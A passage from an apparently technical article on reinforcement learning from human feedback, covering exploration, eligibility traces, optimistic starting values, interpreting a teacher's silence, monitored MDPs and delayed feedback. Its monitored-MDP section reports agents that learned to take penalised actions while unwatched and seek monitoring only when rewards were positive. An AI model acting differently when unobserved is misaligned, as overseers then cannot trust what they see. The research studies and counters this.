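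A higher discount factor also lengthens the delay. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot returns to the same choice after every step. The estimate for the long route settles at about 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and the value of trying the short route once is about 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Most of that 5.5 is praise the robot would have earned anyway, but if the short route's estimate starts at 0, it has to pass 5 before the robot prefers that route. That takes 11 tries, or about 220 visits.

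Learners without a human teacher have the same problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a learner that never chooses at random and has two options, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. If the better option gives 0 on its first try and the other gives 1, the learner never tries the better one again. According to the paper, work from 2023 proved that such failures remain fairly likely even after many initial samples of each option, and even with modest optimism.

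According to *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), this kind of learner escapes an inferior option if that option's average reward, together with what the learner knows about the rewards, is enough to identify it as inferior. A slider could show that an option is inferior if teachers reserve 1 for the best available move and the designer builds that rule into the learner. A steady 0.5 would then imply that a better move exists. With two buttons, the learner can't infer this when the teacher presses "good" for both acceptable and excellent moves.

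### Traces strengthen the first habit

Eligibility traces fade by a factor of γλ at each step, so they have no effect at γ = 0. With the corridor's fading factor of 0.72, they spread the first praise over the whole route that led to it. If the robot makes ten different moves and the teacher presses "good" after the last, all ten estimates rise. With α = 0.2, the earliest rises by only 0.01, but that is enough to beat any untried move whose estimate is still 0, so a single press leaves the robot with a preferred move in all ten places.

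Repetition adds to the effect. If the robot keeps making one move in one cell, that move's trace builds up toward 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6. Each TD error then changes that move's estimate about 3.6 times as much as it changes the estimate for a move the robot has just tried once.

Singh and Sutton (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, removed this build-up by setting the trace to 1 at each visit instead of adding 1. They showed that the usual method gives biased estimates and theirs does not. In the mountain-car task, their version also learned better and was less sensitive to its settings. The change takes one line of code. It stops a habit from gaining extra weight through repetition, but an untried action still gets no credit.

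*Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) proposes a method that also credits moves on other routes that could have brought the robot to the same place. The robot has to estimate those routes from experience, so the method helps little in parts of the task the robot has never entered.

### Updating only the nearby cells

Knox and Stone tested the effect of local updates on live teaching. VI-TAMER sweeps through every cell of the grid, so they also built aVI-TAMER, which simulated 40-step routes from the robot's current cell and updated only the estimates along them. It shared SARSA(λ)'s bias toward nearby states, and they chose it because it learned much faster than most methods with that bias. Both versions used γ = 0.99 and always made the move with the highest value.

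In the continuing task, the 22 robots with full sweeps first reached the goal after an average of 93 steps, and the 19 with local updates after an average of 272 (p < 0.0001). The full sweeps also made about eight times as many updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubted that this explained the difference. With four possible moves in each cell, four times as many updates would have let the local planner search less than one move deeper.

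They also replayed four recorded training sessions through both planners, so that each had the same experience and feedback. The local planner often left distant cells at 0 because it never updated them.

Full sweeps avoid this because they carry value into cells the robot has never visited. If a familiar cell is worth 50, a sweep makes an unvisited cell next to it worth at least 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, since the robot could step back. A little disapproval for staying put is then enough to send the robot somewhere new. If the neighbouring cell is still at 0, the teacher has to cancel nearly all of the value built up by earlier praise. While the robot stays away from the goal, the teacher also can't give feedback on the moves that lead there, which would draw the robot toward it.

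Besides a map, sweeping requires a task with few enough states to update them all repeatedly.

Making the task continuing did not solve the problem for local updates. When another 18 people taught the local learner in the episodic version, its overall success was about the same. Good behaviour may have lasted longer in the continuing task. Among robots that completed a run in the fewest possible steps during their first five attempts, four of 11 in the continuing task (36 per cent) later relapsed into slower routes, compared with seven of nine in the episodic task (78 per cent). With so few robots, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suspected that teachers praise more after a perfect run, which in an episodic task can make avoiding the goal more attractive.

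Their mountain-car experiment, with frozen models of human reward, helps to separate the effects of missing feedback from those of poor estimates. The models came from people who had watched the car reach the top several times, so they included feedback on the final moves. The SARSA(λ) learner used replacing traces and at first chose 10 per cent of its moves at random, a share that halved about every 350 episodes. It still did badly in the continuing task when γ was above 0.9, so feedback near the goal and some random exploration were not enough to make a high discount factor work with local updates.

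Local updates helped in one case. Knox and Stone also ran both planners on the grid with the pit, in episodic and continuing versions of the task, with 14 to 16 teachers in each group. In the episodic version, the local learner was more likely than the full-sweep learner to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.04), probably because full sweeps are good at finding positive circuits, which the local planner often missed. In the continuing version, where these circuits do less harm, the full-sweep learner reached its first goal sooner (p = 0.03).

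Knox and Stone concluded that failing to achieve a bad objective can be better than achieving it. This protection is unreliable because further training can remove it, as it did in the episodic mountain-car task.

The local learner also did better overall with the pit than without it, though the two experiments had different participants. Knox and Stone suggested that the pit served as an intermediate goal. On its way there, the robot visited cells it would otherwise have missed, and the teacher could give feedback on them.

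### Where to start the estimates

Starting estimates at 0 is pessimistic when the teacher is generous. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a continuing task, adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent, for the learner, to keeping the old rewards and lowering every starting estimate by b/(1 − γ). If a teacher's signals average 0.5, a start at 0 is too low by 0.5 at γ = 0, by 5 at γ = 0.9 and by 50 at γ = 0.99. This may partly explain why the mountain-car learner did so badly at the highest discount factors.

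At the junction, with γ = 0 again, different starting values have very different effects. The robot takes the long route first in each case:

| Both estimates start at | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 0 | The short route needs four random tries, about 80 visits |
| 0.4 | The short route needs one random try, about 20 visits |
| 1 | The robot switches on the second visit and stays with the short route |
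| 2 | The robot takes the long route five times in 15 visits, then settles on the short one |

Knox and Stone proposed starting values near the average reward, as in the second row, but left testing them to later work. The method in *Reward Centering* (2024) has a similar effect because it subtracts a running average from each reward. An action that earns less praise than usual then scores below 0, so untried actions look better. In the paper's experiments, adding a constant to all rewards made standard methods much worse on continuing problems but did not affect centred methods. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centring improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

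Those experiments used programmed rewards, whereas a human teacher may stop responding. If the average reward is 0.5 and the program records silence as 0, it treats each silent step as −0.5 until the average falls. The learner may then abandon behaviour that the teacher still wants.

Optimistic starting values, like those in the last two rows, make the learner try everything until experience lowers the estimates. The best starting value for the junction is 1, exactly what the better route earns. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) derived a similar rule in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* for options that succeed or fail at random. Their learner adds imaginary tries and successes to each option's record, then always takes the option with the highest success rate. More optimism makes the learner exponentially less likely to settle permanently on a worse option, but the reward lost in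 early trials grows in proportion. The best starting level is just above the success rate of the best option.

The right amount of optimism depends on how many tries the learner has. Suppose a teacher approves of one action 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent of the time, and the designer adds only imaginary successes. Zhou and colleagues' formula puts the best number of imaginary successes at about 1.5 for 100 tries, 2.8 for 1,000, and zero for five or fewer. The formula is an approximation and assumes the teacher's standards never change, but it suggests that a short training session needs very little optimism.

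The designer also has to know how large the rewards will be. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) makes this point and proposes a method that depends less on this knowledge. Human reward has no fixed scale if people can press a button repeatedly to show stronger approval. A designer could allow for this by starting every estimate at 10, but the robot would then take bad routes more often before abandoning them. If the junction has a third route that earns −1 every time, the robot has to take it eight times before the route's estimate drops below 1. With a start at 1, it would take that route once.

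To the teacher, a robot making those eight attempts seems to be ignoring punishment. Knox and Stone warned that extensive exploration would frustrate, exhaust and confuse teachers, and would give up the fast learning that makes human reward attractive. In their grid, trying all four moves once in each of the 30 cells would take at least 120 steps, more than a quarter of the longest session. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) still lists fatigue, along with delays and cost, as a limit on how long people can supervise training, and proposes a method that works without a person in the loop.

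### Exploring on purpose

Directed exploration favours actions the learner knows little about. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) developed a version for neural networks in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*. A network's estimates usually start near 0, which is the lowest possible value when all rewards are positive. Starting them higher is not enough, because training on familiar actions can also lower the estimates for new ones. They therefore added a bonus that is larger for actions the learner has rarely tried, and used it both to choose actions and to compute the value of the next state. Including the bonus in the next state's value lets the learner plan a route to an unfamiliar area several steps away.

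A learner that plans with a model of its task can build optimism into that model. In *The many faces of optimism* (2008), the learner starts with an overly favourable model and follows the best plan in it. Either that plan is already close to the best possible, or following it gives the learner experience that improves the model. The paper proves that a suitably optimistic model leads to near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time, but polynomial time can still be far longer than a teacher's session.

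Similar problems arise when people train language models by comparing pairs of answers. If the model stops producing a certain kind of answer, nobody can rate it. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that limited preference data can make a model abandon potentially valuable kinds of answers too early, and they add a bonus where past comparisons leave the most uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) constructs a case in which comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference model can leave exploration inefficient for an exponentially long time. It proposes a comparison model that improves during training.

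A person can also take over and show the learner better behaviour that it has not found. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm and could take over at any time. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their corrections were often far from ideal. This kind of help suits a robot that is visibly stuck, but one that has settled for a longer route than necessary is still making progress, so a supervisor may see no reason to intervene.

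Q-OIL gives the learner a small bonus for each corrected step, in addition to a programmed reward for completing the task. The bonus could itself cause lock-in. If it entered the ordinary value estimates, bootstrapping would carry it back to the mistakes that came before the correction, and the robot could learn to get stuck because getting stuck brings help. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep two sets of estimates. The first, Q_task, learns only from the task reward. The second guides behaviour and learns toward the target

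r + bonus + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The bonus affects the value of the corrected step but does not spread to earlier steps, because the next state's value comes from Q_task. It also needs no decay schedule, because it fades as people intervene less and corrections make up a smaller share of the data.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, each with a single supervisor, this method achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives with almost 30 per cent less human effort. In simulation, its success rate stayed about the same while the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. When they merged the two sets of estimates, the success rate fell as the bonus grew.

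## Deciding what the teacher's silence means

When a supervisor takes over a robot arm, the steps they are correcting are obvious. But a teacher with two buttons presses neither on most steps, and the learner's program still has to handle each of those steps.

A learner that receives no feedback after an action has four main options. It can record a reward of 0, as though the teacher had judged the action neutral. It can treat the feedback as missing and leave its value estimates unchanged. It can interpret the silence as feedback, since some teachers withhold praise to show disapproval and others withhold criticism to show approval. Or it can conclude that the teacher wasn't watching and fill in the feedback the teacher would probably have given.

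| What the program assumes | What it does on a silent step |
|---|---|
| The reward is 0 | δ = 0 + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) |
| The feedback is missing | no update |
| The silence is a message | P(policy \| silence) ∝ P(policy) × P(silence \| policy) |
| Nobody is watching | δ = R̂(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) |

Here P(silence | policy) is the chance that a teacher who wants that policy would stay silent after the move, and R̂(s,a) is the average feedback the teacher has given for that move.

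These updates can produce different estimates for the same step. Suppose γ = 0, α = 0.2, and the teacher has praised a move so consistently that its estimate is 1. If the teacher is silent the next time the program makes that move, recording 0 lowers the estimate to 0.8, while skipping the update or filling in the average leaves it at 1. A program that interprets silence as feedback raises or lowers its confidence in the move, depending on when the teacher usually stays silent.

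### How thinner praise wears an estimate down

Suppose the teacher approves of a move and presses "good", worth 1, with probability p each time the robot makes it. The program records silence as 0, so the average reward is p. With γ = 0, each visit changes the expected estimate as follows:

E[Qₙ₊₁] = (1 − α)E[Qₙ] + αp

Starting from Q₀ and repeating this n times gives

E[Qₙ] = p + (1 − α)ⁿ(Q₀ − p)

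The second term shrinks toward zero, so the expected estimate approaches p. The estimate therefore depends on how often the teacher responds and on what they think of the move.

Now suppose the teacher has been praising the move on 80 per cent of visits, and its estimate has settled near 0.8. A rival action in the same state has an estimate of 0.4, left over from early training, when the teacher sometimes praised it. The teacher then starts to respond on only 20 per cent of visits. With α = 0.2, the expected estimate for the good move falls like this:

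| Visits since the praise thinned out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.584 | 0.507 | 0.446 | 0.397 |

After five visits, the estimate is below the rival's 0.4, so a robot using these estimates changes its behaviour even though the teacher never changed their mind. A smaller step size only delays the switch, which comes after 22 visits when α = 0.05.

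The rival move's estimate is out of date because SARSA updates only the actions the robot takes, so the rival keeps a value from when the teacher responded more often. If the robot had kept trying the rival, and praise for it had also become four times less frequent, the rival's estimate would have dropped to about 0.1 and the good move would still have ranked first.

A particular robot may switch earlier or later than average. Four silent visits in a row lower the estimate from 0.8 to 0.33. The chance that any four visits in a row are all silent is 0.16 per cent at the old rate of praise and 41 per cent at the new rate.

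If the teacher is still there and presses "bad" when the robot takes the rival action, that action's estimate drops from 0.4 to 0.12 and the robot returns to the good move. If nobody responds, the rival's estimate drops only to 0.32. The robot still returns to the good move, but when that goes unanswered again, its estimate falls to 0.317 and the robot switches back to the rival. It then alternates between the two while both estimates keep falling.

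With γ above 0, the loss spreads to earlier states. Take a corridor robot with γ = 0.9 that always goes right, in a session that ends at the door. Its estimates settle at these values:

| Chance of praise | Q(1, right) | Q(2, right) | Q(3, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every move | 2.17 | 1.52 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 on the first two moves, 0.2 on the last | 1.68 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 on every move | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

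In the middle row, the teacher responds to the move in cell 1 as often as before, but the estimate for that move still falls by 0.9² × 0.6 ≈ 0.49. If praise becomes rarer along the whole route, these losses add up, so the estimate in cell 1 falls by 1.63, compared with 0.6 in cell 3. In a task that never ends, every estimate along the route would fall from 8 to 2.

Eligibility traces carry the loss back to earlier moves sooner. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.2, one arrival at the door without feedback lowers the estimate for the last move by 0.16, for the one before it by 0.115, and for the first by 0.083. Without traces, the loss would take two more trips to reach cell 1.

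### Why teachers go quiet

Teachers respond less as training goes on. An early record of this comes from Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chat through text. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let anyone there reward or punish it. Every few minutes, on average, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people or staying quiet. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about one for every 20 actions.

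Cobot learned a separate policy for each person. Its most active teacher, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly preferred roll calls, a word game in which people join in if they agree with a statement. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with probability 0.99. Yet User M gave less feedback over time, and so did User S, another dedicated teacher whose preferences Cobot had learned. The average reward from all users, the usual measure of success, also fell, so by that measure Cobot was getting worse while it was learning what these two people wanted.

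Isbell and colleagues proposed two explanations. Satisfied users may see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. Users may also get bored, since people in LambdaMOO valued novelty and a popular feature could become an irritant. The right update depends on which explanation is true, because the estimate for roll calls should fall if User M is tired of them but stay where it is if User M is satisfied.

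A silent teacher may also be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier reports of declining feedback could mean either that teachers tire or that they mainly reward improvement, which becomes rarer as the learner gets better. Handbooks of behaviour modification recommend the second pattern, and advise reducing rewards gradually once an animal or person has adopted the behaviour.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students give feedback to TAMER agents that were learning Tetris. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The researchers mostly expected the first group to give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well. But what the students were told made little difference to how often they gave feedback or how well the agents learned. This counts against the idea that teachers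 go quiet because they decide their job is done, since students who thought they were critiquing a recording had no teaching job to finish. Both groups could still have had a simpler habit of responding less to routine good play.

In the second experiment, some agents chose moves they rated as worse whenever the teacher's recent feedback dropped off. Teachers gave these agents more feedback overall. If teachers had gone quiet only because they were tired, worse moves should not have prompted more feedback, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

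A teacher who goes silent out of fatigue or satisfaction still approves of the move, but recording the silence as 0 lowers the move's estimated value.

### Leaving the estimates alone

If the program updates its estimates only when it receives feedback, less frequent praise slows learning but does not change where the estimates settle. In the example above, the good move's estimate settles at 1 whether the teacher responds on 80 per cent of visits or 20 per cent. A SARSA(λ) program should still update its traces on silent steps, or the next press will not update the estimates for the moves that led up to it.

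Skipping silences can also make errors permanent. If the teacher praises a wrong move by accident, the move's estimated value rises to 0.2 and stays there until the teacher punishes it. A teacher who shows disapproval only by withholding praise will never do that. Recording silence as 0 would gradually bring the estimate back down.

With γ above 0, skipping also stops value from reaching the steps that get no feedback. This happens to free the corridor robot from its loop. The teacher never responded when the robot stepped back from cell 3, so with λ = 0 the estimate for that step stays at 0, while going through the door is worth 1. But the estimate for a necessary step that the teacher never comments on would also stay at 0.

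Skipping silent steps doesn't protect a learner from weak praise either. MacGlashan and colleagues found this when one of them used a Wii controller to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three, and after each new decision the teacher had to repeat feedback on earlier ones. In the back-and-forth task, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while it was learning about the cylinder, and it drifted off course when it was time to return.

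MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the way TAMER interprets feedback caused the problem. They showed this in the simpler test with the ball and the cylinder, where a single press for staying still made the robot drive forward.

Suppose TAMER's model predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. If the teacher then presses once for staying, the reward is 1, and with a step size of 0.5 the prediction for staying drops to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, below the 4 for driving forward. A teacher who presses five times at first and once later can therefore cause unlearning even while giving feedback at every step.

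COACH avoids both kinds of unlearning, because silence leaves its policy unchanged and even weak praise makes the praised action more likely. This suits a teacher who has gone quiet because there are no more improvements to reward. But COACH learns nothing when the teacher withholds praise on purpose.

The comparison of the five behaviours is a case study with one teacher, who also helped design COACH. The result of the simpler test is more general because it follows from the update rule.

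### Treating silence as approval or disapproval

Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore the rest. A dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, the dog could infer from silence that it did something right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues built learners that make this kind of inference in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015).

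Their model describes a teacher with three numbers. The teacher misjudges a move with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ after a move they consider correct, and with probability μ₋ after one they consider wrong. The chance of silence is then

after a correct move: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong move: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the corridor robot thinks it equally likely that the teacher wants left or right in cell 2. It goes right and hears nothing. With ε = 0.05, which is between the error rates of 3.4 and 8.5 per cent that Loftin and colleagues estimated in their studies, it should draw these conclusions:

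| Teacher's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if right is correct | Silence if right is wrong | New probability that right is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) makes these updates for a teacher whose habits the designer specifies in advance. I-SABL works out the habits during training. If a teacher's presses have already made the correct action clear in some situations, the learner can check how often that teacher stayed silent after correct and wrong actions there. It then applies the answer to situations where it has had little explicit feedback. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest score:

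score = w × (praises − punishments) + v × (silent steps)

The weight w is positive. The weight v is positive if this teacher seems to be silent more often after correct actions than after wrong ones, and negative if the opposite seems true. The program recalculates the weights and the policy in turn until the policy stops changing.

Loftin and colleagues tested these learners with volunteers who trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog had to run toward the correct edge. In the first study, SABL assumed that teachers both praised and punished, so it ignored silence. The two competing learners averaged the feedback as numbers, and one skipped silent steps while the other recorded them as 0. The dog learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions with SABL, 17 per cent with the learner that skipped silence,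 and 19 per cent with the one that recorded 0.

The last two figures are almost equal, so this study shows no sign that recording silence as 0 did extra damage. The task is probably the reason. A correct direction's average of ones and zeros stays above 0 however often the teacher is silent, while wrong directions that the teacher punished had averages below 0. Less frequent praise could cause the dog to unlearn a correct direction only if a wrong one had a positive average.

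In the second study, the dog learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions with I-SABL and 23 per cent with SABL. The two algorithms differed little while the dog was learning the first three quarters of the task, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what a teacher's silence means.

The benefit of I-SABL depends on who is teaching. In 125 of the 227 sessions in these two studies, the teacher mostly praised correct moves and ignored wrong ones, but Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of their volunteers from dog-training groups. Paid online workers both praised and punished in 446 of the 519 sessions that met a minimum standard, and silence from teachers who do both carries much less information.

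I-SABL seems to learn about as quickly as SABL does with the correct assumption about the teacher. Loftin and colleagues tested both with simulated teachers in a grid world with 192 possible tasks. When the teacher both praised and punished, I-SABL identified the task in 44 steps on average, and SABL with the correct assumption took 47. When the teacher mostly praised, I-SABL took 69 steps. SABL took 153 when set to assume that this teacher did both, and it failed in most runs when set to assume that the teacher mostly punished. The simulated teachers followed exactly the model the learners used, so real teachers would probably be harder to interpret.

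Teachers can also change their habits partway through training. One participant rewarded every correct response at first, then only some of them at random as the dog improved, and ignored wrong responses throughout. Early on, silence meant the dog was wrong, but later it was only weak evidence of a mistake. Loftin and colleagues found that 85 per cent of sessions in the first study kept to one strategy, but someone who trains a home robot for months has more time to change.

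A learner that misses such a change can quickly unlearn good behaviour. Suppose SABL assumes a teacher who mostly praises, and the teacher praises going right in cell 2 three times. Each praise is 19 times as likely if right is correct, so the odds that it is correct rise from even to 19³ = 6,859 to 1. The teacher then leaves. Each silence after the robot goes right is about 6.1 times as likely if that move is incorrect, so after five of them the robot considers left more probable. I-SABL has some protection because it can revise its estimate of how often the teacher is silent after correct moves. But it assumes that the teacher's habits stay the same throughout training, and it cannot represent a teacher who has left.

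### When nobody is watching

A household robot spills water while its owner is out. The owner would have pressed "bad" if they had seen it, so the lack of feedback doesn't make the spill acceptable. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning. In the monitored version, every move earns a reward, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the learner sees it. When the reward is hidden, the learner receives the symbol ⊥ instead of a number. It still aims to maximise its total reward, including the hidden rewards.

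Interpreting a teacher's silence is a different problem from sparse reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that a learner with sparse rewards sees every reward, and most of them really are 0.

Recording a hidden reward (⊥) as 0 can do worse than cause unlearning, because it can teach a learner to take penalized actions while unwatched. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, a learner moves between three places and can choose on each move whether to be watched. One round trip earns −10 on the way out and +2 on the way back, for a total of −8. Another earns −1 and +1, for a total of 0, so it is the better trip. But a learner that records ⊥ as 0 can go unwatched on the way out and ask to be watched on the way back. It then records a total of +2 for the worse trip and keeps making it.

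Parisi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a nine-cell grid, where Q-learning agents could see rewards only while being monitored, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. Agents that recorded unseen rewards as 0 walked through cells with a penalty of 10 when unmonitored, and asked for monitoring when there was a positive reward to see. Agents that skipped updates on unobserved steps avoided the penalty cells but kept asking for monitoring, because they had never learned the value of acting without it. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, these agents moved at random whenever it was off.

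The method that worked in every version filled in the missing reward. The agent kept a running average, R̂(s,a), of the rewards it had observed for each action in each state, and used this average in every update, even when it could see the current reward. Parisi and colleagues proved that the method converges to the best policy if the agent can keep reaching every state, can somehow observe the reward for every action, and always sees either the true reward or ⊥. It can take up to twice as long as an agent that sees every reward, because the averages need enough observations to become accurate.

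The average solves the problem of a human teacher praising less often, since a move that has received only praise keeps an average of 1 however rarely the teacher responds. But the last condition of the proof fails if a teacher who is present stays silent to show disapproval. Suppose such a teacher accidentally praises a wrong move once. The move's average is then 1, and each later silent visit moves its estimate closer to 1. If the program skipped those visits, the estimate would stay at 0.2.

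The proof also requires the learner to see every reward eventually, but some rooms may never have anyone in them to give feedback. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) drops this requirement. When a reward can never be observed, its method converges to the policy with the best worst-case result.

A neural network can instead guess the hidden rewards from similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants. They confirmed that recording hidden rewards as 0 and skipping them both still lead to poor policies when a network replaces the table. When the robot could observe rewards in only one half of a room, it learned to water the plants in the other half about equally well.

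The same guessing led the robot to water cacti when the researchers added them to the unwatched half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. To fix this, the researchers trained 500 reward models that agreed about familiar plants but could differ about unfamiliar ones. They then repeatedly drew ten models at random and improved the policy against the most pessimistic of them. In a test with several new kinds of plant, the retrained robot did only about a fifth as much watering of the kind that the original robot had watered most, and it still watered the plants it knew.

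### Acting differently when the teacher is away or quiet

A robot that can tell whether its teacher is paying attention can change how it behaves as well as what it learns from silence. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) gives the example of a robot that puts away cups. It should try new methods while someone is there to stop it, and keep to a trusted method when it is alone.

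Their robot learns from a programmed task reward by Q-learning and uses the teacher's feedback to adjust its choices. If an action has received d more praises than punishments, the program puts the probability that it is good at

Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

where C is the chance that any one press is correct. With C = 0.9, one praise gives 0.9 and two give 0.99. Silence leaves d unchanged, so it can't cause unlearning here. The program multiplies this probability by the one that Q-learning gives the action, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

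While the teacher is watching, half of the robot's choices are actions the teacher has not yet seen, where possible, and the rest are actions that have received more praise than punishment. When the teacher is away, the robot chooses only from these praised actions, if there are any. In simulations of a robot pushing a cup across a table, this raised total reward by 44 per cent when the teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, but by only 6 per cent when the teacher watched all of them.

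A study with a real robot was less conclusive. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues analysed data from ten people, who gave feedback in some periods and sat behind a curtain in others. Over 20 attempts, robots that took attention into account did not do significantly better than those that didn't (p = 0.79). Their advantage was larger when the researchers continued the training in simulation, but still not significant (p = 0.085). The researchers set the periods of attention in advance, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a robot has to detect attention for itself.

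In the experiment by Knox and colleagues, the Tetris agents behaved worse when feedback dropped. This brought more feedback, but it was unclear whether the agents learned to play better as a result. Loftin and colleagues cite related work from 2013 by Li, Hung and others, which encouraged teachers to give certain kinds of feedback.

A learner's reactions may also change what its teacher's silence means. When Loftin and colleagues had the virtual dog cry out after each punishment, 24 per cent of sessions relied mainly on praise, compared with 10 to 14 per cent without the cry. The difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect it if people avoid punishing a dog that seems to suffer, in which case their silence would more often mean disapproval.

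Deliberate mistakes make sense only if a teacher is present to correct them, so a robot needs a way to detect whether a quiet teacher is still there. The teacher can often provide this information directly. The TurtleBot's controller, for example, let the teacher pause and resume training. With such a control, a program can stop recording silence as zero when the teacher presses pause, and it has to interpret only the silences that occur while someone is watching.

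## Attaching late feedback to the right action

When a teacher presses a button, the program has to work out which action the press is about. A person takes about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to see what happened, judge it and move a finger. Some teachers watch a whole attempt and score it at the end. In fields such as advertising, feedback can arrive after a delay of unknown length, mixed with feedback on other actions.

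### From seconds to steps

The learner is affected by the number of actions that fit into the delay, and that depends on how often it acts:

| Learner | Time per action | Actions in 0.2 to 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic arm | 5 ms | 40 to 160 |
| TurtleBot | 33 ms | 6 to 24 |
| Mountain car | 150 ms | 1 to 5 |
| Grid-world robot | 800 ms | 1 or fewer |

The delay also varies between people. *At Human Speed* (2018) puts the average reaction time to a visual stimulus at about 250 milliseconds and notes that practice shortens it. Teachers also need time to decide what they think, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) cites evidence that less avid users take longer to decide.

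Knox and Stone found that teachers can label individual actions when the actions are several seconds apart, but not when the learner acts several times a second. Their Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so the agents needed no correction for delay.

A delay does little harm while the learner repeats the same action. A TurtleBot that drives forward for a second makes about 30 identical decisions, so a button press that comes six decisions late is still attached to "forward". Late feedback can be attached to the wrong action when the robot has just changed what it is doing, and teachers are often reacting to that change.

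### Why traces alone do not fix it

Suppose a robot drives down a hallway and chooses a move every 0.1 seconds. It swerves around a vase and then drives straight on. The teacher presses "good" for the swerve, but the robot has made six more moves by the time the program records the press.

SARSA(λ) corrects the estimated value of each move in proportion to its eligibility trace. With γλ = 0.9, the latest move has a trace of 1 and a move k steps earlier has a trace of 0.9ᵏ. Over a long drive the traces add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The swerve, six moves back, has a trace of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so it gets about 5 per cent of the total correction. The six later moves get 47 per cent between them, and the moves before the swerve get the rest.

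Tuning the trace barely helps, because the swerve's share of the credit is (1 − x)x⁶, where x = γλ, and this is never more than 5.7 per cent. The latest move always gets the most credit, although the teacher can't have reacted to it yet. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) makes the same objection to any method that credits actions by how recent they are, because a late reward breaks the assumption that recent actions matter most.

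More training does not remove the error. Suppose the robot swerves around the vase on three runs out of four and clips it on the fourth, and the teacher's "good" (+1) and "bad" (−1) arrive equally late. The robot rejoins the same line after either move, so both signals arrive while it is driving straight through the same spot. The average reward recorded there is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A thousand more runs would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise, but the correct value is 0 because the teacher has no opinion about driving straight there.

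Bootstrapping then carries the 0.5 to other places. If the run ends at that spot and γ = 0.95, the estimates settle at these values:

| Move | If presses came on time | Six moves late, λ = 0 | Six moves late, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Clip the vase | −1 | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Drive straight, six moves later | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without traces, the learner gives the swerve and the collision the same value, 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37, because both lead to the spot worth 0.5. It would also value entering the hallway at that spot from a side room at 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48, although nobody has praised that move.

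With λ = 0.95, a share λ⁶ ≈ 0.74 of each estimate comes from the press that actually followed the move, and the rest comes from the average:

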